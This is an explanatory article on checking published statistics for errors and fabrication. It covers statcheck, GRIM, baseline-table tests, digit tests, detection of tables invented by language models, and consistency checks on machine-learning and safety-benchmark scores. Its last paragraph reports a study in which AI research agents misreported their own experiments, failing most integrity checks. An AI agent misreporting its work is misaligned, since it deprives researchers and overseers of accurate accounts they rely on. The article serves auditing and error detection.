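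That study also looked at articles selected for five common types of correction. Statcheck flagged 798 inconsistencies in them, and 97 (12.2%) had to do with the correction. The share was a third for the Greenhouse-Geisser correction (which adjusts the degrees of freedom when researchers measure the same people repeatedly), 9% for Bonferroni and zero for two others.

Schmidt was therefore right about individual flags, but the developers were right about the survey, because removing 12% of the inconsistencies would still leave psychology with a great many. An author who has used a Greenhouse-Geisser correction has good reason to ask for a manual check before anyone publishes the flag. Authors can avoid the problem by reporting the corrected degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value, as the manual advises.

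### Results the program cannot see

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 short made-up results. The program skipped results with square brackets, a semicolon in place of the comma, or a comma in a large number, such as t(1,234) = 5.6. It also skipped a line with a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both impossible. Unlike a spellchecker, which underlines words it does not recognise, statcheck leaves unrecognised results out of its report, so many typing errors prevent the affected result from being checked.

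The program also picks up some statistics it shouldn't. Böschen labelled the same made-up result with each letter of the alphabet, in upper and lower case. statcheck picked up 46 of the 52 versions and treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. Few of those labels occur in real papers, but R² (a measure of how well a model fits the data) does, and the program treated that as chi-square too.

Böschen wrote a competing program for extracting statistics, and invented examples cannot show how often these failures happen in practice. The developers' own figure, that statcheck reads 61.2% of results, is a better guide, and it supports the main objection. With the one-tailed setting on, statcheck finds 85.3% of the errors in the results it reads. If the unread results contain errors at the same rate, it finds about 52% of all errors. Böschen quotes the same figure from Schmidt.

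Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors goes too far. The program lists every result it has read, so authors checking a draft can see what it left out and check the rest themselves. Böschen's objection is much stronger when someone screens thousands of papers and counts every unflagged paper as correct. Pleunes has built a version that uses a language model to read results in other formats.

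### Journals that adopted statcheck

Some journals now run statcheck on manuscripts during peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compares two journals that adopted the program, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not, before and after the change. The comparison covers more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies became less common in both pairs, but the decline was considerably steeper in the pair that used statcheck. The same was true of inconsistencies that changed whether a result was significant.

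This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because the control journals show what was happening in the field anyway. It is still weaker than a randomised trial, because the two journals chose to adopt statcheck, and editors who care about reporting errors may well have made other changes around the same time. *Psychological Science*, for instance, had also begun awarding badges to papers with public data. Nuijten and Wicherts describe their support for the tool as preliminary. A trial could randomly assign manuscripts to review with or without the program, so that the two groups otherwise differed only by chance.

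Even a trial would need a better way to count errors. In this study, statcheck was both the treatment and the measuring instrument, so the decline covers only errors in results the program can read. An author can also clear a flag by changing a correct p-value to match a mistyped t-value, which lets the paper pass without making it more accurate.

### Papers with no test statistics

Nuijten and colleagues limited their survey to psychology because a pilot study had found that few journals in other social sciences use the APA format. The problem is worse in computing. Groß (2020), in *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, ran statcheck on 114 studies of how people deal with computer security. About half reported their tests too incompletely to check, often giving a p-value with no test statistic. (One of the papers was Groß's own, and statcheck flagged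 it.)

Significance tests are customary in studies of human behaviour, but many machine-learning papers contain no test statistics. They report accuracies, error rates or averages over several training runs, usually in tables. Alignment research is similar, apart from some experiments with human participants. When statcheck scans a paper without test statistics, it prints "statcheck did not find any results", and an automated audit should record that paper as unchecked.

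## Results that are possible but unlikely to come from real data

A paper with no impossible means or mismatched p-values can still contain improbable numbers. To test for them, a checker makes an assumption about how honest data behave, then calculates how often such data would look at least as strange as the printed numbers. A very low probability means that either something rare happened or the assumption was wrong, which can happen for reasons other than invented data.

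The idea dates from the 1930s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher re-analysed Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas and found that the results fitted the theory too well. According to the statistician Richard Gill, quoted in *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014), Fisher calculated how often chance would produce a fit this good, whereas researchers normally calculate how often it would produce one this bad. He then combined these probabilities across many experiments.

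### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, and most papers include a table comparing the groups' age, weight and so on before treatment. If the assignment was random, any differences in this table are due to chance, and their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who invent a trial often make the groups too alike, because they want the trial to look well run.

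The anaesthetist John Carlisle turned this into a test and applied it to one researcher's trials in 2012. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 papers (Klang and Olsson, 2026, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*).

Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients with mean ages of 54.1 and 54.2, both with an SD of 10. The typical chance difference between two such means is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 2 years. The t-value is therefore 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, which gives p = .96. Carlisle's method uses 1 − p, here .04, so low values mean that the groups are very alike. Suppose the other four rows of the table give .08, .11, .06 and .10. None of the five values is remarkable, but they can be combined:

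1. Convert each value to a z-score, the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. This gives −1.75, −1.41, −1.23, −1.55 and −1.28.
2. Add them up: −7.22.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of rows, √5: −3.23.
4. Convert back to a probability: .0006.

Only about one honest trial in 1,600 would have groups this alike. (The full method calculates each p-value in two or three ways and keeps the least extreme.)

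The third step assumes that the rows are independent. But heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so if two groups happen to match on weight, they will probably be close on blood pressure too. If every pair of the five z-scores had a correlation of 0.8, the divisor would be 4.58 instead of 2.24, and the combined value would be an unremarkable 0.06.

Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials on varied medical topics, taken in sequence from PubMed. By chance, 10% of trials should fall below .05 or above .95, but 26.2% did. Most of the excess came from trials whose groups were too different (18.3%, compared with the 5% expected by chance). Groups were too alike in 7.9% of trials.

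Klang and Olsson conclude that this indicates problems with randomisation, but it could have more ordinary explanations. Authors sometimes confuse the SD with the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group size. Allowing for that mistake lowers the share from 26.2% to 20.6%. Assuming instead a correlation of 0.8 between all the variables in a trial lowers the original share to 9.2%, slightly below what would be expected by chance. But few trials can have variables that closely related, and with a correlation of 0.2 the share is still 22.9%.

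Barnett, van Zwet and Wilkinson (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated honest trials and checked whether each trial's p-values were evenly spread. The check produced many false alarms when the data were skewed (like lengths of hospital stay), heavily rounded, or yes/no answers from small groups. Some real trials also assign participants in ways that deliberately keep the groups similar, which can also make the p-values uneven. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* uses one remedy, comparing a trial's p-values with those from a large number of authentic trials instead of assuming an even spread.

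Barnett and colleagues also built a program that finds baseline tables in published papers and tests them, including the percentages that Carlisle's method leaves out. They tried the test on ten trials by Yuhji Saitoh, which Carlisle and others had already identified as problematic. From the first trial onwards, it gave a probability of essentially 1 that something was wrong. The older check for evenly spread p-values gave an inconclusive p = .09 after all ten trials, using means alone. When they ran the program on 2,245 published trials, some of the flagged tables had only an unusual layout or a reporting error. They recommend it for targeted checks of suspected trials or authors.

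Passing the test does not prove honesty either. One group of researchers tested spine surgery trials and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* disputes this, arguing that published numbers can neither establish nor rule out fraud without an investigation.

### Standard deviations that are too similar

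People who invent data often forget that the standard deviation (SD) should also vary by chance from group to group. For roughly bell-shaped data, the SD of a group of n people typically differs from the true SD by about SD / √(2n).

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn uncovered two cases of fraud in psychology, including that of Dirk Smeesters, by looking for standard deviations (SDs) that were too similar across groups. One of Smeesters's studies had three groups of 15 people, with SDs of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Sampling error should typically move each SD about 4.6 (25.1 / √30) from the true value, yet all three are within 1.1 of each other. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) simulated 100,000 sets of three such groups, and only 1.2% had SDs this similar.

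Such a match between groups is weak evidence of fabrication by itself, since 12 in every 1,000 honest studies would show it. The groups may also match for an innocent reason, such as the same people taking part in all of them. The case becomes much stronger if the pattern recurs across several studies or the raw data confirm it. The economist Blattman, who posted the abstract of Simonsohn's paper on a blog, worried that someone who understood the method could invent more convincing data.

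### Digit tests

Benford's law is about first digits. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, such as the populations of towns, low first digits are more common than high ones. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit d is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of first digits are 1 and 4.6% are 9. A checker counts the first digits and tests whether their shares differ from the expected ones by more than chance would allow.

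Many genuine datasets don't follow Benford's law because their range is narrow. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all start with 1, and an AI model's accuracies on a set of similar tests might all start with 8 or 9. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, lists conditions for applying the law that psychology data seldom meet, including a range from 1 to 100,000 and at least 250 numbers. Crone also cites studies in medicine, accounting and biology in which the law separated fabricated papers from genuine ones.

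A second test checks how often each last digit appears. If the measurements are precise enough, the last digit is practically random, so each of the ten digits should appear about 10% of the time. The test needs at least 50 numbers, and it fails if people round to the nearest 5 or 10. It can also fail if the possible values are too far apart. For instance, success rates from 20 attempts are always multiples of 5%, so their last digit is always 0 or 5.

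### Effects that are too large, and too many successes

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. In the pigs-can-fly spoof, the Kool-Aid drinkers scored 1.32 points higher than the water drinkers and the SD was about 1.38, so d is 0.96. Crone cites a survey of psychology in which the median effect was equivalent to a d of about 0.32.

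The test assumes that honest studies of the same question find effects of similar size. A checker compares the suspect effect with those from comparable studies to see whether it is far larger. A much larger effect might be legitimate if the researchers used a stronger treatment or a more precise measure. It might also come from a labelling mistake. If a paper reports a standard error as an SD, for example, the Cohen's d calculated from it will be five times too large in groups of 25.

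A related test checks whether a paper has too many significant results. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a significant result if the effect is real and has a particular size. If a paper reports five independent studies, each with a power of 60%, the probability that all five find a significant result is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. For ten such studies, it is about 0.6%.

This calculation assumes that the paper includes every study the researchers ran. Often they have left out failed studies or p-hacked, so a suspiciously perfect record is poor evidence of invented data. The checker also needs the true effect size, and usually has to estimate it from the same published results.

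### Researchers who invented data on request

To find out how well such tests work, Hartgerink and colleagues paid researchers to invent data. In the first study, 39 psychology researchers made up means and SDs for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. They knew statisticians would try to catch them, and the three best fabricators could win an extra $50. The team compared their inventions with real data on the same four experiments from 36 laboratories.

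In the second study, 28 researchers invented data for individual participants in a Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Hartgerink and colleagues compared the invented data sets with 21 real ones. The table shows how many data sets some of the tests flagged at a threshold of p < .01 (.05 for last digits).

| Test | Invented data sets flagged | Genuine data sets flagged |
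|---|---|---|
| Non-significant p-values too close to 1 (differences between the sexes) | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
| SDs too similar, all groups together | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| SDs too similar, comparable groups only | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Benford's law, average reaction times | 28 of 28 | 21 of 21 |
| Last digits | at most 2 of 28 | 2 of 21 |

The version of the test in the second row flagged everyone because it relied on the wrong assumption that distances in miles and numbers of births per day should have the same spread. A variant with the same flaw but a different measure of similarity flagged no one. When the test compared only similar groups, it produced no false alarms but missed 30 of the 39 invented data sets.

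Effect size was better at distinguishing invented results from genuine ones. Given one invented and one genuine anchoring result, choosing the larger effect would identify the invented one about 74% of the time. In the Stroop study, 25 of the 28 invented effects were outside the range of the genuine ones. The fabricators apparently knew the direction of the effect but not how small it usually is.

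In the Stroop study, ranking the data sets by the similarity of their SDs also separated invented from genuine data perfectly. But every genuine data set also failed the test at the usual thresholds, with p-values of .006 or less, so a checker with no genuine Stroop data for comparison would have accused everyone. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, and argue against widespread or automatic use of the tests.

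Eleven of the fabricators in the anchoring study said they had used a random number generator. Their effects were harder to recognise. In the same kind of paired comparison, they were correctly identified 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 77% to 82% for the others. The groups were small and the Stroop study did not show the same difference. Still, someone who simulates data around a realistic effect would probably be hard to catch with any of these tests, and language models make such simulations easy to write.

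### Retracted psychology papers

Crone objected that inventing data for an experiment is artificial, and tested published papers instead. The sample was 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data and 366 comparison articles that, where possible, came from the same journal and year and used similar methods.

Effect size again differed most clearly. The median d was 0.95 in the retracted articles (almost the same as in the pigs-can-fly spoof) and 0.57 in the others. Crone could compare 36 of the retracted articles each with its own comparison articles, and 19 of them had significantly larger effects. That is a recall of 53% among the articles that could be tested, or 27% of all 70. Crone did not run the same test on each of the comparison articles, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The sample also probably makes the test look better than it is, because many retracted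 psychology papers are by Diederik Stapel, and investigators had treated Stapel's very large effects as a sign of fabrication.

The other tests did not help. The p-value analysis, which looks for too many high p-values, flagged none of the retracted articles and 3% of the comparison articles. Non-significant results made up 26.7% of the tests in retracted articles and 26.1% in the others, so the fabricators did not report more successes. (This compares raw shares and takes no account of power.)

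GRIM passed 98.0% of the means in retracted articles and 98.5% in the others, and GRIMMER's results were similar. Few articles gave the size of each group, so Crone often had to estimate it by dividing the total number of participants by the number of groups. Crone suggests that wrong estimates may have hidden errors. But a wrong group size should also make many correct means fail, so a pass rate this high may mean that GRIM had little power to detect errors in many of these means.

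Statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted articles than in the others. Inconsistencies that left significance unchanged affected 5.9% of p-values in the retracted articles and 9.3% in the others, while more serious ones affected 0.9% and 1.8%. Crone suggests that fabricators take extra care to avoid suspicion. A simpler explanation is that some fabricators invented a data set and analysed it with ordinary software, which would produce consistent statistics.

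### Tables invented by language models

A language model can now write a whole paper, including results from experiments that nobody ran. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried to detect such papers from their tables. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the abstracts of real papers on language processing and had it write new papers on the same topics with made-up results. After filtering, they had 976 fabricated papers and 1,012 recent papers by humans.

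The main idea is that a language model easily imitates the labels in a table but has more trouble with the numbers. A second language model is used to measure this by predicting each table piece by piece. Its perplexity measures how hard the table was to predict. A perplexity of 5, for example, means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely options.

TAB-AUDIT runs the second model on the table twice, once with the numbers hidden and once with only the digits. If the perplexity is 5 for the labels and 12 for the digits, the mismatch is 12 − 5 = 7 and the score is ln(1 + 7) = 2.1. A high score means the numbers are unusual for a table with such ordinary labels.

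TAB-AUDIT adds simpler measures, such as the number of rows and columns, how often values repeat and how many decimals they have. Rows in human tables were about twice as likely as rows in GPT-4o's tables to contain the difference between two other numbers in the row, as happens when authors list an improvement over an earlier method. GPT-4o's columns were about twice as likely to rise or fall without interruption. A standard classifier combines all these measures into one score per paper.

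Huang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of human papers. On papers it had not seen before, the best version caught 93.3% of GPT-4o's fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human papers. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 21.8% of the papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model that had played no part in the detector's training. The 21.8% figure is a better guide to practice, since an auditor will rarely know which model a fabricator used. In another experiment, a simpler version with a different second model caught 89.8% of the GPT-5.2 papers but wrongly flagged 14.9% of human papers.

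The mismatch between labels and numbers caught only 14% to 21% of GPT-4o's papers by itself, depending on the second model, while the shape of the tables alone caught 85%. So the detector had mostly learned how GPT-4o lays out a table, which may explain why it did so badly on GPT-5.2. A table's layout is also weak evidence of whether its numbers are real.

The threshold may not carry over to other papers either. When Huang and colleagues screened 1,469 papers from a leading language-processing conference, the detector flagged 17, or 1.2%. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 73 flags if every paper was genuine. Huang and colleagues treat the flags as a reason for manual review, not as evidence of misconduct. They also note that the score uses the median across a paper's tables, so it could miss a single invented table in an otherwise normal paper.

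A more basic problem for auditing research done by AI is that all the AI-written papers in the benchmark were fabricated and all the genuine ones were written by humans. The benchmark therefore didn't test whether the detector can distinguish invented results from real results that an AI wrote up. The detector could easily flag a paper by an AI agent that ran an experiment properly and formatted its own tables, and might well miss one by a person who typed invented numbers into a normal-looking table.

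## Arithmetic checks on machine-learning and safety-test results

Most results in alignment papers are percentages of yes/no outcomes. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer, and an attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. If a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, the refusal rate is a mean of whole numbers, so GRIM applies to it.

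### Percentages of a known number of prompts

Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 88.5% of 150 harmful prompts. That would be 132.75 refusals. With 132 refusals the rate is 88.0%, and with 133 it is 88.7%, so 88.5% is impossible.

A model's answers vary, so researchers often run the same prompts several times and pool the answers. This brings the possible percentages closer together:

| Runs pooled | Answers | Nearest possible results | Is 88.5% possible? |
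|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 132 (88.0%), 133 (88.7%) | No |
| 2 | 300 | 265 (88.3%), 266 (88.7%) | No |
| 3 | 450 | 398 (88.4%), 399 (88.7%) | No |
| 4 | 600 | 531 (88.5%) | Yes |

A checker therefore needs to know the number of runs before calling 88.5% an error. Even with three runs, 88.5% could result from averaging percentages that were already rounded. For example, runs with 132, 133 and 133 refusals out of 150 have rounded rates of 88.0%, 88.7% and 88.7%. The average of those three rates rounds to 88.5%, although the exact average rounds to 88.4%.

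For percentages reported to one decimal, GRIM rejects 85% of random values when there are 150 answers and 40% when there are 600. With 1,000 or more answers, it can't reject any. That limit is 100 answers for whole percentages and 10,000 for percentages with two decimals, so even decimals that seem needlessly precise help a checker test larger samples.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests whether language models know the foundations of early reading, using 137 items, and reports accuracy to two decimal places. It measures capability, not safety, but its results have the same form as a refusal rate. The top score of 99.27% is 136 correct answers, and 98.54% is 135. But no number of correct answers out of 137 gives Muse Glimmer 30B's score of 91.73% (125 is 91.24% and 126 is 91.97%). The likely explanation, given in the caption, is that accuracy covers only the items that received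 a score. If four answers went unscored, 122 out of 133 is 91.73%. A program that extracted the 137 but ignored the caption would wrongly report an error.

### What a confusion matrix rules out

Alignment researchers also build classifiers, for example to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A confusion matrix counts a classifier's right and wrong decisions. Here is one for an invented test with 300 requests:

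| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is 190 out of 200, or 95%. Precision is 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 270 out of 300, or 90%.

The 270 right decisions consist of 80% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones. Dividing by the total gives a formula that holds for any test set:

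accuracy = share harmful × recall + share harmless × specificity

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative requests in the test set, so it must lie between them. If a paper reports 80% recall and 95% specificity, the accuracy cannot be 97%, whatever the mix of requests. This check doesn't require the number of requests, so it still works on test sets that are far too large for GRIM.

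It becomes stricter if the paper says how many requests were harmful. For instance, if half of them were, the accuracy has to be 87.5%. The formula also works in reverse:

share harmful = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

An accuracy of 90% implies that a third of the requests were harmful, as in the table. For the accuracy to be 97%, −13% of the requests would have to be harmful, which is impossible.

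Precision often depends heavily on the share of cases that are positive. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculate in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that a classifier with 80% recall and 90% specificity has a precision of 88.9% if half the cases are positive, but only 0.8% if one in 1,000 is. If a paper describes a monitor with that recall and specificity, states that one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and gives a precision near 90%, these figures can't all describe the same transcripts. Perhaps the precision comes from a test set in which half the transcripts contained misbehaviour.

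The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is a kind of average (the harmonic mean), so it must lie between precision and recall. In the example above it is 84.2%.

The rule that F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall can fail when a paper averages each score over the harmful and harmless classes. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and the classifier flags 50 of the harmful ones and nothing else. For the harmful class, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. For the harmless class, precision is 50%, because only 50 of the 100 unflagged requests are harmless, and recall is 100%, because the classifier flagged none of the harmless requests. F1 is 66.7% for both classes. The paper would correctly report an average precision of 75%, recall of 75% and F1 of 66.7%, even though the harmonic mean of the first two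 figures is 75%.

### Standard errors and repeated runs

Many papers print a margin after a percentage, such as ± 0.4, without saying what it measures. Readers may assume it is the standard error, which estimates how far the percentage would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of similar prompts. For a share p of N yes/no answers, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

For 132 refusals out of 150 prompts, the refusal rate is 88% and its standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. If a paper reports 0.4 points, that number must measure something else, because a standard error of 0.4 points would require about 6,600 prompts.

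The reported uncertainty may be the standard deviation across repeated runs. Three runs on the same 150 prompts, with 132, 132 and 133 refusals, have a mean of 88.2% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This standard deviation measures how much the model's behaviour varies on those prompts, but not how much the result depends on which prompts were chosen. Reporting either the standard deviation or the standard error is legitimate, but a reader who mistakes 0.4 for the standard error will think a two-point difference between two models is reliable, when a different set of prompts could easily reverse it.

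Pooling repeated runs of the same prompts reduces the standard error less than the formula implies. For a rate of 88.5% over 600 answers, the formula gives 1.3 points. But if the answers come from four runs of the same 150 prompts, they are not independent, and the right figure is between 1.3 and 2.6 points. Similar prompts cause the same problem. If the 150 prompts are ten rewordings each of 15 requests, the true standard error is probably larger than the formula suggests. A checker should therefore be more suspicious of a reported standard error that is smaller than the formula's result than of one that is larger.

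The formula also becomes unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 150 attacks succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero, which makes the safeguard look perfect. An exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 2.4%, so about one attack in 40 could still succeed.

The spread between repeated runs can be implausibly large. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested models three times on 100 grammar items in each language. Accuracy in the best and worst of the three runs typically differed by 22 percentage points, whereas sampling noise should produce a gap of about 10. *M-GATE* attributes the difference to genuine instability in the models. But if a model answers each item independently, instability can't be the whole explanation, because even pure guessing would give a gap of only about 10 points, so something probably shifted many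 answers together within a run.

### Testing whether any confusion matrix fits

The rules above compare two or three scores at a time. György Kovács and Attila Fazekas wrote a free program, mlscorecheck, that can test many scores together. The user enters the number of positive and negative cases, the reported scores and the number of decimals. For a single test set, the program then works as follows:

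1. It picks a possible number of true positives (harmful requests that the classifier flagged), starting from zero.
2. For each reported score, it calculates which numbers of true negatives (harmless requests left alone) would give the printed value, allowing for rounding.
3. If one whole number satisfies every score, a confusion matrix exists and the scores are consistent.
4. If not, it tries the next number of true positives. If it runs out of numbers, the scores can't come from the test set described.

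Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. The reported scores are a recall of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 of 0.4894. The recall implies 81 true positives. The accuracy implies 931 correct decisions, so 850 were true negatives. That leaves 19 missed positives and 150 false alarms, which give an F1 of 162 / 331, or 0.4894, matching the reported score. An accuracy of 0.8474 would have been impossible, because no whole number of correct decisions out of 1,100 rounds to it.

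Once the numbers of positive and negative examples are known, only two of the four counts in a binary confusion matrix are free to vary. Two reported scores are therefore often enough to calculate the others, and each additional reported score can be checked against the calculated value. This makes a paper that reports five scores much easier to test than one that reports only accuracy.

A second example in *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) contains the kind of mistake the program is meant to find. The test set has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, and the reported accuracy is 0.6801. According to the paper, two confusion matrices fit the reported scores, with 743 true positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. But 743 and 4,031 add up to 4,774 correct decisions out of 7,000, which is an accuracy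 of 0.6820. No matrix fits both 0.6801 and the two other scores in the example. An accuracy of 0.6821 would fit both matrices, so 0.6801 is probably a typing error.

Cross-validation makes the search harder. Researchers with little data often divide it into parts called folds. With five folds, they train the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. They may then pool the decisions or average the five scores, and they often don't report which they did. In one of Fazekas and Kovács's examples, the average recall over five folds is 73.91%. If a checker treats the 502 positive cases as one pool, 371 true positives give 73.90% and 372 give 74.10%, so the correct figure looks impossible. Baygin and colleagues likewise found that fold averages in their simulated scores failed the test only when checked as pooled scores.

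To check a score averaged across folds, the program has to find whole numbers for every fold at once. Even five folds with ten positive and ten negative cases each allow roughly ten billion combinations, so it uses integer linear programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy inequalities without trying every combination. This works for only four scores: accuracy, recall, specificity and the average of recall and specificity. If the paper doesn't include how the cases were divided into folds, the program can try every possible division when the data set is small.

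### Artificial cases in the test set

Researchers have applied these tests to attempts to predict premature birth from the womb's electrical signals. Several papers had reported almost perfect predictions on a data set with 38 positive and 262 negative records. One team reimplemented the methods from 11 papers and concluded that the original researchers had probably created artificial positive cases before dividing the data into folds, so near-copies of the training cases ended up in the test sets.

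Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion about one of these papers from its scores alone. It reported 91.39% recall, 97.33% specificity and 94.47% accuracy, which together imply that the share of positive cases was (97.33 − 94.47) / (97.33 − 91.39), or about 48%. In the real data, 38 of 300 cases are positive, less than 13%. The paper mentioned that its authors had raised the number of positive cases to 244, which is 48% of the new total of 506.

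The formula is only approximate for averages over folds, so Fazekas and Kovács also tested all 918 ways of dividing the original records into five folds. None could produce the reported scores, but with 244 positive cases the program found a division that could. Arithmetic exposed this flaw in the experiment's design only because the flaw changed the number of test cases.

In 1,000 simulated experiments with this flaw, the program detected 71% when the scores had four decimals, and fewer when they had two or three. Typing errors can be easier to catch. On three skin-cancer classification tasks, the program detected a change of 1 in the last digit of the accuracy in practically every simulation with three decimals.

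Fazekas and Kovács write that the tests have no false positives. This is true in the narrow sense that a failure proves that the scores and the assumed experiment do not match. But the scores may be correct and the assumption about the experiment wrong. One skin-cancer paper failed on four of its eight sets of scores because it used an unusual weighting, and the inconsistencies disappeared when Fazekas and Kovács allowed for this weighting.

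### How common the errors are

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) made the first large count of errors in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*. They examined 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They used an earlier tool, DConfusion, to rebuild the confusion matrices where possible, then looked for contradictions. In 60 results, for example, the scores implied a different share of faulty components from the one the paper stated.

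Altogether, 262 results (10.7%) were inconsistent, and they came from 16 papers. Seven papers ran many significance tests without correcting for the number of tests. One paper had both problems, so 22 of the 49 papers, or 45%, contained an error.

The survey has a few inconsistencies of its own. In the text, the number of results with too little information to check is 823, but in a table it is 715. The table is probably right, because 715 plus the 262 inconsistent and 1,479 consistent results equals the total of 2,456. The text also has one mention of errors in 22 out of 35 papers. Three of those 22 were not among the 35 papers with enough information to rebuild a matrix, so the correct figure is 19 out of 35.

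Fazekas and Kovács object that DConfusion does not account for averaging over folds and so can raise false alarms. This may have inflated the count a little, although Shepperd and colleagues allowed recomputed scores to differ from the printed ones by up to 0.05, far more than the difference in the fold example above. A bigger limitation is that the papers all came from one area of machine learning, and some appeared in journals with a poor reputation.

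Later results from medical imaging are no better. Fazekas and Kovács tested the 100 most-cited papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph shows a bright disc on a dark background that makes up about 30% of the pixels. A program can easily tell that the background contains no vessels, so counting those pixels raises its accuracy score. About 30% of the papers reported scores that were impossible whether the whole image or only the disc was counted. For the rest, the test showed which pixels had been counted, and many papers had ranked methods by scores that were not comparable.

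They also looked at the ten most-cited papers from a survey of skin-cancer classification. Seven could be tested, and five of those had at least one inconsistent set of scores. Three of the five had only one to three inconsistent sets, probably because of typing errors. In another, all 20 sets were inconsistent, and none of the explanations they tried accounted for this.

Several members of Shepperd's team returned to bug prediction in Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*. They found 427 issues in 101 papers, and only one paper had none. The audit looked at matters such as missing code, missing benchmarks and paywalls, and did not rebuild confusion matrices, so the count is not evidence that arithmetic has become worse since 2019.

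The audit also contains a good example of a wrong denominator. One table has a column headed as percentages of 97 papers. It lists 17 papers that used the Matthews correlation coefficient as 16.8%, but 17 out of 97 is 17.5%. The 16.8% is correct for all 101 papers, including four for which the measure made no sense. The other percentages in the table are correct for 97.

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) takes a different approach and compares papers with the output of their own code. It found 20 mismatches in 13 papers, or 57% of the papers studied. Five were transcription errors and four were rounding errors. (A count and a percentage together can reveal a missing total: 13 papers are 57% only if there were 23.)

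None of these surveys covers alignment research, so the rate of such errors there is unknown. The figures from other fields suggest it is worth measuring.

### Which safety results can be tested

GRIM can test a safety result only with a stated number of cases, and often that number is missing or ambiguous. An attack success rate might be a share of requests or of attempts. If researchers try each of 50 harmful requests ten times, a rate of 12.4% is possible as 62 out of 500 attempts but impossible as a share of the 50 requests. GRIM also cannot check results from large tests, although the rules about accuracy and F1 still apply to them.

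Even when a paper states the number of prompts, the impossible 88.5% of 150 could have an innocent explanation:

- **Graded answers.** If a second model awards each answer 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 point, a total of 132.75 points is possible, and that is 88.5%. With whole grades from 0 to 10, every percentage with one decimal is possible and GRIM is useless.
- **Dropped cases.** If two prompts produced no usable answer, 131 refusals out of 148 give 88.5%.
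- **Weighted averages.** If the model refused 91 of 100 prompts about weapons and 43 of 50 about fraud, the rates are 91% and 86%. Their average is 88.5%, although the model refused 89.3% of all the prompts.

Averaging over several test sets can also break the rule that accuracy lies between recall and specificity. Suppose one set has 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests, and a classifier has 90% recall and 50% specificity on it. A second set has 10 harmful and 90 harmless requests, and the classifier has 50% recall and 90% specificity on it. Accuracy is 86% on both sets, but recall and specificity both average 70%.

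These checks are almost useless for some measures, such as the AUC, which papers on monitors often report. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. With 100 bad and 200 good cases there are 20,000 pairs to compare, so practically any AUC with three decimals is possible. The AUC also can't be calculated from a single confusion matrix, because it depends on how the monitor ranks all the cases.

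*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a safety-related study of how AI research agents misreport their own experiments, does state its numbers. Nine agents each attempted 15 problems, which makes 135 submissions. An integrity check passed 21 and failed 114, which also totals 135. The 540 judgments the study re-analysed work out to exactly four per submission.

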